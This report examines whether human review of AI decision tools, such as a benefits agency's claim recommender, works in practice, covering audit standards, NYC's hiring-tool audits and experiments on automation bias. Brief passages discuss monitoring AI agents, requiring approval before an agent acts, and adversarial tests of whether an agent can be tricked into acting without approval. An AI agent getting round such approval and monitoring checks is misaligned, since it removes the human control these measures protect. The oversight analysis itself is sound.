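IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk, because few people will read a long technical log. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. A benefits agent could ask, "Stop Ms Khan's £410 monthly payment from Friday? Her March payslip shows £1,900", with a link to the payslip. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for either approval or rejection, so that approving isn't quicker than rejecting. Reviewers may still end up pasting the same sentence into every box.

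IMDA also proposes monitoring the approvers. A low override rate or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping, and unusual patterns may identify reviewers who need help. These measures do not prove inattention, so they are useful mainly for deciding what to investigate. Punishing reviewers for fast approvals would teach them to wait before clicking.

Software can also monitor the agent and raise an alert when it behaves oddly, and IMDA mentions using other agents for this. The alerts may flag problems that a tired reviewer misses. They also create another queue for people to review, so the agency needs to decide who answers the alerts and how many that person can handle.

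### Why the right to stop needs a fallback

Suppose the duty manager learns that the tool may be misreading payslips. If she stops it, 1,800 claims a day will go to six people. At 20 minutes for a claim without the tool, they could decide 135 a day, so the backlog would grow by 1,665 a day and 8,325 people would be waiting after a five-day working week. She will be strongly tempted to leave the tool on and ask the vendor for an update.

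A narrower stop, in which reviewers manually decide only the 90 claims with handwritten payslips, would help less than she might hope. Those claims would take 30 hours, a full day's work for four of the six reviewers. The other two would have to check the remaining 1,710 recommendations at about 32 seconds each.

The agency therefore needs reserve staff, such as former caseworkers who now work in other teams and still have the legal power to decide claims. Twenty of them, together with the six reviewers, could decide 585 claims a day. That is about a third of the total, so the agency also needs to prioritize claims. It could start with people who have no other income and continue existing payments at the old rate.

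The reserve staff also have to remember how to do the work. IMDA warns that employees who rely on agents can lose their skills, which makes it harder for an organisation to keep operating when the agents fail. The agency could maintain those skills by deciding 2% of claims entirely by hand, which would take 12 hours of work a day.

Three kinds of contract term would make the manager's decision easier. The first is fee relief, under which the agency does not pay for days when the tool is off. The vendor will want to limit this to confirmed faults, but a manager who must pay if her suspicion proves wrong will wait for proof. A fair compromise would be full relief for a confirmed fault and half for a suspension in good faith, up to ten days a year. Even full relief covers little of the cost of a suspension. If the tool costs £1,000 a day and each of the 20 reserve staff costs £200, the agency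 saves £1,000 a day and spends £4,000. It could ask the vendor to contribute to manual processing, up to a fixed limit, when the vendor is responsible for the fault.

The agency also needs exit support in case the vendor cannot repair the tool. The vendor should hand over the case records in a format other software can read, keep them accessible for perhaps six months, and help with the move at agreed rates, even during a dispute. According to FedScoop, GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value if the government terminates the order because of the contractor's failure. On a $400,000 order, an agency with $160,000 in decommissioning costs could recover at most $100,000.

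The contract should require the vendor to take part in a test of the manual procedure twice a year. The agency would turn the tool off for half a day and have the reserve staff decide real claims. It would check whether they can still log in, the claim files open without the tool, and the automatic refusal letters stop. The agency could also use the manual procedure if the vendor suspended its access, which some vendors' terms allow without notice.

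## What audit standards check about human review

Once the benefits agency has rules for overrides, escalation and appeals, it may want an auditor to confirm that they work. Its vendor may also produce a certificate and call the tool "audited". Even if done competently, either audit could miss reviewers who confirm refusals without reading them, because few standards direct auditors to examine that part of the process.

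### Three things an auditor can examine

A management system audit examines how an organisation runs its AI, while a product audit examines the tool itself. To audit a control in operation, an auditor picks one safeguard, such as the review of refusals, and checks what staff did over a period.

| Type of audit | Question about human review | Typical evidence | What could be wrong despite a pass |
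|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Has the organisation decided who reviews, and does it check that they do? | Policies, training records, minutes, interviews | Reviewers confirm refusals unread |
| Product | Can a reviewer see the evidence and change the result? | Design documents, tests of the software | The buyer allows ninety seconds per claim |
| Control in operation | Did reviewers examine the claims they signed off between January and June? | A sample of claims, the log, observation | Reviewers read the files but missed the errors |

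A vendor can pay for either of the first two without involving its customers. The third requires access to the agency's staff and case records, so the agency has to commission it. The audit right in the EU's model clauses would not help, because it covers only the supplier.

The *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, call for an independent assessment of the customer at least once a year, with third-party services included at regular intervals. The people who manage the AI systems should not influence or control the assessment. At the benefits agency, the manager who set the target of 300 claims a day should therefore not choose which claims the auditor sees.

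### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if following it would prevent the problem, and it operates effectively if people did follow it throughout the period. Many software vendors give customers a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on controls over matters such as security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months.

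Suppose the agency requires a reviewer to read the claim file before any refusal goes out. An auditor can judge the rule's design in an afternoon by reading it and trying the software. To judge how the rule operates in practice, the auditor might pick 60 refusals from the past six months, including some from the busiest weeks, and check the log to see whether the reviewer opened each file and for how long.

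The audit result depends heavily on how the agency words the control. If the control is "a reviewer confirms every refusal", an auditor checking 60 refusals will find 60 confirmations and record a pass, even if each took four seconds. The agency would fail on the same 60 cases if the control were "a reviewer reads the claimant's evidence before confirming". Organisations usually write their own controls, and vague controls are easier to pass.

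HITRUST, a certification scheme that began with the security of health data, has a draft requirement on human intervention. The assessor considers separately whether a policy exists, whether the organisation measures the control, and whether it deals with the problems it finds. But the example measure only indicates whether the application "allows" people to evaluate outputs and intervene, so a tool with a working override button could do well on it even if nobody had used the button for a year.

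An auditor could go further and have an experienced caseworker decide the sampled claims again. This is the best evidence described so far, but a small sample can miss wrong decisions. Suppose the tool is wrong on 90 of 1,800 claims a day, and reviewers correct half of those errors and add none. Then 45 decisions, or 2.5%, are still wrong. An auditor who re-decided 60 random claims would have more than a one in five chance of finding no wrong decisions, and might report that the review worked well. Auditors can get a clearer result from far fewer cases by using seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output placed in the queue.

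### The UK's audit toolkit

The AI audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes a page called *Human review*. Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog launches data protection audit framework to help organisations improve compliance* explains that the ICO has published toolkits for nine areas, including AI, which organisations can use to assess their own compliance. The ICO also carries out audits itself, either by agreement or compulsorily under the Data Protection Act 2018.

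The page sets out two "control measures". The first is meaningful human review of AI decisions, where appropriate, by people with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge them. The ICO expects organisations to, among other things, train reviewers, check their qualifications and give them a "manageable caseload". That goes beyond the five criteria in the ICO's draft guidance. The toolkit gives no figure for a manageable caseload, but an auditor at the benefits agency could question whether ninety seconds is long enough to read a claim file.

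The ICO also expects a log of overrides with the reasons for each. Such a log leaves out the cases where a reviewer agreed with the recommendation, which are where rubber-stamping would occur. If the agency's reviewers changed 36 of 1,800 recommendations in a day, the log would omit the other 1,764.

Reviewers should be independent and "able to influence senior-level decision making", and the organisation should show this in job descriptions and reporting lines. An auditor can check an organisation chart quickly, but it would not usually show that a reviewer's manager gets a bonus for clearing the backlog, so the auditor would also need to ask about targets and pay. If a third party does the reviewing, the organisation should check that it does so at appropriate stages and "as directed". A contractor told to confirm or change 300 claims a day may be working as directed even if that pace is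 too fast for proper review.

The second control measure addresses the opposite danger, that reviewers' mistakes will make the system's future decisions worse. The ICO wants the vendor and the organisation using the system to keep separate review processes, and it wants a way to reopen decisions if, for instance, there is "one rogue human reviewer". Under this measure, the log should cover review decisions generally and what the reviewer considered, so it will also show when reviewers agreed with the system.

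The most direct test of reviewers is "mystery shopping", an option the ICO suggests under the second measure. The ICO's wording is confusing, as it describes providing deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This probably means that the organisation plants misleading information to find out whether the reviewer notices and disagrees. Mystery shopping is listed among the "options to consider", so an organisation could do everything the ICO expects without ever trying it.

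According to the ICO's *A guide to AI audits*, an audit typically checks whether staff follow the policies and tests whether the controls are adequate. The ICO agrees the scope with the organisation beforehand, and neither document requires the auditor to sit with a reviewer. The toolkit page still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the UK replaced in February 2026, so an organisation using it should check the current law.

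### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that AI vendors cite, has been a European standard since 18 March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). It covers organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so the benefits agency could seek its own certificate. The audit would then include the agency's reviewers, whom the vendor's certificate does not cover.

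The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and its effects on people, assign responsibilities, and audit its own performance internally. The organisation chooses controls from an annex and must justify any it leaves out. Human oversight is covered mainly in the guidance on responsible use, which includes having people check outputs and giving them authority to override those outputs. The standard does not set a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

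*ISO 42001 human oversight*, a guide from Sprinto, which sells compliance software, advises organisations to be ready to show who can intervene and how. It adds that auditors want evidence of real actions, approvals, training and records. By that account, a policy alone would not be enough, but a dozen well-documented overrides might be. The agency's reviewers could produce that many in a morning and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

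The general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, divide the initial audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditor mainly reviews documents and decides whether the organisation is ready for stage two. In stage two, the auditor uses interviews, records and observation of activities to evaluate whether the system is in place and effective. Shorter audits follow at least once a year, and the organisation must renew its certificate after three years. The auditor must observe some activities, but these need not include human review of AI outputs. The auditor also judges effectiveness largely against the organisation's own objectives. For example, if an agency's objective is to review all claims within two days, a team can meet it by working quickly and carelessly.

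ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for certifiers, including rules on the competence of their auditors and the time an audit should take. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unofficial guide, says third-party certification became credible only once this standard was in place, in the second half of 2025. A buyer who receives an older certificate should ask whether the certifier has since been accredited under ISO/IEC 42006. A competent auditor is more likely to ask for the log of review times, but even with the new standard, certification doesn't test the reviewers themselves.

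Buyers should also ask for the vendor's "statement of applicability", the document in which a certified organisation lists its controls and explains any exclusions. A vendor that makes its customers responsible for review may have only minimal oversight controls of its own.

### The European drafts and ISO/IEC 42105

The standard most likely to affect how vendors build review screens in the EU is still a draft, and its numbering has changed. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, referred to prEN 18229-1 as a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies have since split it into three parts. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, while transparency is now in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3. A tender that uses the old reference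 to require human oversight will therefore cite the logging standard instead.

The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is considerably more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on bringing the system to a safe state. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload and testing for automation bias. Part 3 came out in August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

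The clause on testing could be the most valuable to buyers, because Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias. If the final standard requires vendors to run a test, the agency can ask for the results and who took part. It would learn little about reviewers who have ninety seconds per claim from a test that gave the vendor's volunteers an hour for ten claims.

Part 3 is "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore mainly a product standard, although it also covers how vendors should specify the measures they leave to the deployer. Part 1 has the same focus, and its only clause on recording the people involved in a review is in the section on remote biometric identification. The agency would still need the logging entry in its Annex F.

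Once the EU cites a standard like this in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Until then, a vendor that says it "complies with prEN 18229" is referring to a draft that can change without notice. The draft carries a CEN-CENELEC warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

The international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, is also at the draft stage. Comments closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). The standard's title describes it as "guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Guidance gives recommendations, so a vendor can't normally obtain a certificate for following it. The agency could still use it to write its own controls and have an auditor check them.

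### AIUC-1 and the GAO framework

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also sells insurance for agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists six principles and places human oversight under accountability, alongside audit trails and logging. The standard differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in the amount of technical testing. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, divides the evidence into three types: adversarial testing, technical controls and policies. The adversarial tests simulate thousands of attacks on the agent.

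Tests of this kind could give the benefits agency good evidence that an agent can't stop a payment without approval, even if someone tries to trick it, but they would not show whether the approver had read the request. The accountability requirements summarised by Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial site, include plans for AI failures, approval of changes and tamper-evident logs. All of these would help someone investigate a wrong decision afterwards.

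AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. It earns more if more agents pass, but it also has to pay if an insured agent causes a loss, which its supporters argue gives it a reason to test honestly. That argument is reasonable for a data breach that costs a customer millions, but weaker for human review of benefit claims, because the insurer has nothing to pay when a claimant accepts a wrong refusal. To its credit, AIUC has recommended to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that AI incident reports identify human oversight as a possible source of failure and inadequate escalation as a type of failure.

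The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow. One of its practices is to define procedures for human supervision of the AI system. The framework is well suited to auditing an agency that uses AI because it covers both the organisation and the system. Auditors decide in their audit plan how closely to examine individual human reviews.

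| | Policies and records | Sample of reviewed cases | Observation of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | Expected | Suggested as one way to test the review process | Not required, and mystery shopping is optional |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Required | The auditor decides which records to sample | Some activities, not necessarily review |
| AIUC-1 | Required, with technical tests of the agent | Not one of its three types of evidence | Not one of its three types of evidence |
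| GAO framework | Expected | The auditor decides | The auditor decides |

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The notice must mention that candidates can ask for an alternative selection process, but this doesn't give them a right to human review. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, explains that employers don't have to provide an alternative unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

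The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet that test under the city's rules. The employer can rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a person's judgement.

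An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its managers give the score no more weight than the CV. The law doesn't require the employer to show that they weigh the CV at all. If managers open only the CVs of the candidates with the highest scores, the score has decided the outcome for everyone else. The ICO found this happening in British recruitment. The White House rules for federal agencies avoid this problem by applying whether or not a person oversees the decision.

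Many employers have argued that their tool falls outside New York City's law on AI in hiring because it doesn't entirely replace human decision-making, according to Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), which quotes him, also notes that the original proposal would have covered most such tools. Under a strict reading of the law, the employers' argument is wrong because the law also covers a tool that "substantially assists" a decision, but each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

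For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, since an employer without one may have no tool to audit or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case based on the published figures could cost much more.

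The audits that do exist are quite narrow. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach 0.8.

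For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may use a very different cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, and the required figures would not show this.

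The figures also don't cover what the manager does next. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. An auditor could include the managers, but is only required to calculate a ratio from the tool's outputs, without observing managers or examining overrides. The published ratio would be the same whether a manager corrected the tool's bias or added to it.

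Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83%, some candidates' race or sex was missing, and in several, more candidates had missing data than complete data. About one audit in six used "test data" instead of records of real candidates, and some of these assigned random scores to invented applicants. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so a published audit may contain little or no data about the employer that posted it.

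One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most candidates' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. Staff at the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when they checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its formal workbook for such checks or its access to the city's technology office.

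The comptroller's auditors also tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 line as if they had a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. This is a good example of testing a control in operation. The documents alone would have shown only that the city had a complaints line and received very few complaints, which might have suggested that employers were behaving well.

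Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to investigate all the potential violations, saying it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

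The department has become more aggressive since then. It has a new commissioner and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October 2026 it proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement this year, for $131.5 million, was over delivery workers' pay, not hiring tools. Connecticut has drawn on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027. It chose notices to candidates over bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

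### Whether process standards certify paperwork

New York's experience is a reason to audit more than the tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who have audited tools under Local Law 144, proposes adding governance and risk assessment to the bias statistics. Many causes of poor review are organisational. Testing the benefits tool would not reveal that reviewers have ninety seconds per claim or that their manager ranks them by number of overrides, but an auditor can discover both in a day by interviewing staff and reading their targets.

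Process standards also produce the records that any better test of human review depends on. A management system has to keep working after the first audit, when the vendor has updated the tool and many reviewers have changed jobs.

The main criticism is that an organisation can pass by producing documents. The organisation chooses most of its controls, sets its own objectives and pays the certifier, who wants to keep the client. The auditor comes for a few days, usually on agreed dates. Staff may then focus on producing records that satisfy the auditor. The State of Oregon, for example, matches the form containing its "it's on me" declaration to the headings of a widely used federal risk framework. A folder of signed declarations would be easy to audit, but it would not show whether officials had read what they signed.

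This criticism is largely right about human review, because none of the frameworks in the table requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. Process standards are still worth keeping, since the weakness comes mostly from the objectives that organisations choose. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 has to check whether the organisation measures what it said it would measure and acts on the results. If the benefits agency set an objective that reviewers correct at least 80% of wrong refusals in a quarterly test, the auditor would have to ask for the results, and the agency would have to explain itself if it had never run the test.

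## What studies show about how reviewers perform

Researchers have come closer than auditors to measuring how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. In experiments, they have given participants deliberately biased or wrong advice and recorded what the participants decided. Some workplace records also show how often staff disagreed with a tool, or how long they spent on each case.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

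*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more for picking someone who had worked quickly or repaid generously.

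About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

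The professionals did not follow either tool blindly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. For buyers, this means that reviewers can disagree with a tool often and still pass on its biases.

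Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and the professionals earned only about €4 to €6 each. They also chose between two people, whereas the benefits agency's reviewers check a recommendation about one person. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants gave some idea of how they decide at work. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well.

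### Screening applicants with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on racial bias led by the University of Washington. The researchers recruited 575 people in the US through an online research platform, and 528 provided usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose that candidate.

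Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations. The "moderate" bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed it. The "severe" version recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
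|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who called the recommendations poor were still influenced by them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, but few participants had much of it.

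In the study behind the 90% figure, participants had to choose three of four suitable and equally good candidates, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. "Favouring" white candidates meant taking two of them instead of one, and participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. The study therefore shows how readily people follow a recommendation in a close call, but not whether they would turn down a clearly better candidate on a machine's advice. Close calls are common in hiring, though, and a tool that always favours one group in them can shut out another entirely.

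Participants also saw only one round at each level of bias, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. Real recruiters see many more cases but may look at them less carefully. The recruiters in the ICO's study often didn't open the answers of low-scoring candidates, while these participants had all five CVs in front of them.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Medical test cases usually have a single right answer, which hiring decisions rarely do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of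 the cases.

Doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with suggestions that included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

The average may understate the harm, because half the suggestions in the faulty set were correct. If the whole gap came from the other three cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. It also didn't include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

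Wrong AI suggestions seem to mislead experienced reviewers too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's staff cite a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

### What workplace records reveal

Researchers who plant errors know how many there were to find, but an employer's records usually lack that number, so a low override rate is hard to interpret.

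In the best-known example, staff at Poland's job centres changed a jobseeker's computer-assigned category in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. Most staff lacked time to consider the result in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

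Other evidence makes it unlikely that overrides were rare because the tool was excellent. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the category that got the least help. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Many offices therefore seem to have kept accepting the system's results despite having little faith in it.

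Poland's government decided to abolish the scheme by December 2019 after a Constitutional Court ruling, not because of overrides. The court held in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out in law what data the tool could use. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that researchers had focused on individual staff's mental shortcuts. It also traces weak oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

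RisCanvi, a statistical tool used in Catalonia's prisons, has a similar record. It estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent, and helps staff decide matters such as parole. About 100 employees, called "validators", confirm or change the risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives a senior official's estimate, not a published count, that the validators' conclusion matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

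The campaign group Eticas believes that staff mostly accept RisCanvi's result by default. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts, so validators may often have had no good reason to change its result. Validators also work from the same interview answers as the algorithm, which would produce some agreement even if they were careful. But Castillo Ocaranza also finds the tool more lenient than the experts, so validators who formed their own view would probably raise the risk level fairly often. With 95% agreement, they could have raised it in at most 5% of cases.

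Reoffending figures don't settle whether validators should often have overruled RisCanvi. In official data from 2014, more than four in five of the prisoners it flagged as a risk did not reoffend, but a person with a 30% chance of reoffending can be a genuine risk and still not reoffend.

Eticas has since published a critical audit of RisCanvi. The audit found that the tool directly affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people as of 2022 (Euronews, 2024). The Catalan justice department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity". Even if that finding is right, it doesn't show whether validators would notice when the tool was wrong.

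Review times can be more revealing than override rates. The Cigna doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 refusals. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so this is strong evidence that the doctors didn't examine individual cases. It doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because software can check billing codes accurately without a doctor.

Approval rates for AI agents' requests also need careful interpretation, because a programmer who approves 19 of 20 requests may be clicking without reading or may have received 19 harmless requests. Evidence on how people supervise agents is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who work with software agents, finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual, and describes a resulting disconnect between research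 and practice.

### Conditions that improve review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This supports making it as quick to override the AI as to agree with it.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The Dutch regulator's draft suggests this approach.

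According to the same summary, explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The Supervisor's staff describe an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. A link to the payslip behind a benefit refusal should be safer than a fluent paragraph about the claimant's "income profile", because the reviewer can compare the figures in seconds.

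The most encouraging recent result concerns warnings about uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into its suggestions for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion. Three AI models from different families set the colour by rating the suggestion's accuracy.

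The doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the researchers tested both signals together, it is unclear which one helped. A traffic light could also backfire if it showed green for a wrong answer, since that would give reviewers another reason to accept it. Before paying for such a feature, the agency should check whether the tool is wrong more often on the claims it marks red.

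The evidence for training is weaker. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from faulty advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. This seems more promising than lectures about bias, but it is a recommendation, not an experimental result. In the University of Washington study, some participants took a test of their unconscious racial associations before screening candidates. They appeared to choose about 13% more candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

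The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Reviewers who start with a week of correct recommendations may therefore stop looking closely. The agency could include some incorrect recommendations in their training cases from the first day.

### When people and AI do better together

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) is the largest recent study of review in a real workplace. It covers 58,765 job vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list and only search. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

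Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of a woman's chance of selection to a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a lower ratio means that women were under-represented.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
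| List and searches combined | 0.85 |

Recruiters corrected much of the AI's imbalance when they chose from its list, but they still did slightly worse than colleagues who ignored it. The combination did better overall because recruiters could then find other candidates. A reviewer who can only "confirm" or "reject" has no equivalent second step. At the benefits agency, the closest equivalent would be letting reviewers look for missing evidence and correct the figures behind a recommendation.

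The comparison was not randomised, because recruiters decided when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's own suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used it, at 0.71, so the type of job may explain some of the difference. The ratio measures gender balance, not whether recruiters found the best people. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result, though the study openly reports the AI's bias.

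*Better Together* (2025) found in two experiments that finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-led interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. The AI-led interviews may have been especially useful because the jobs were technical posts for people early in their careers, whose CVs reveal little. The result shows that the extra information helped, but not whether people used it better than the AI would have alone.

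Reviewers can also lose the benefit of accurate AI advice. In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did better by itself (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money for a similar reason. AI models have improved greatly since then, so reviewers may now have fewer errors to catch and more chances to override correct advice. In benefits work, reviewers' main advantage is likely to be information the tool lacks, such as what a claimant explains on the phone.

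### Green's case against relying on reviewers

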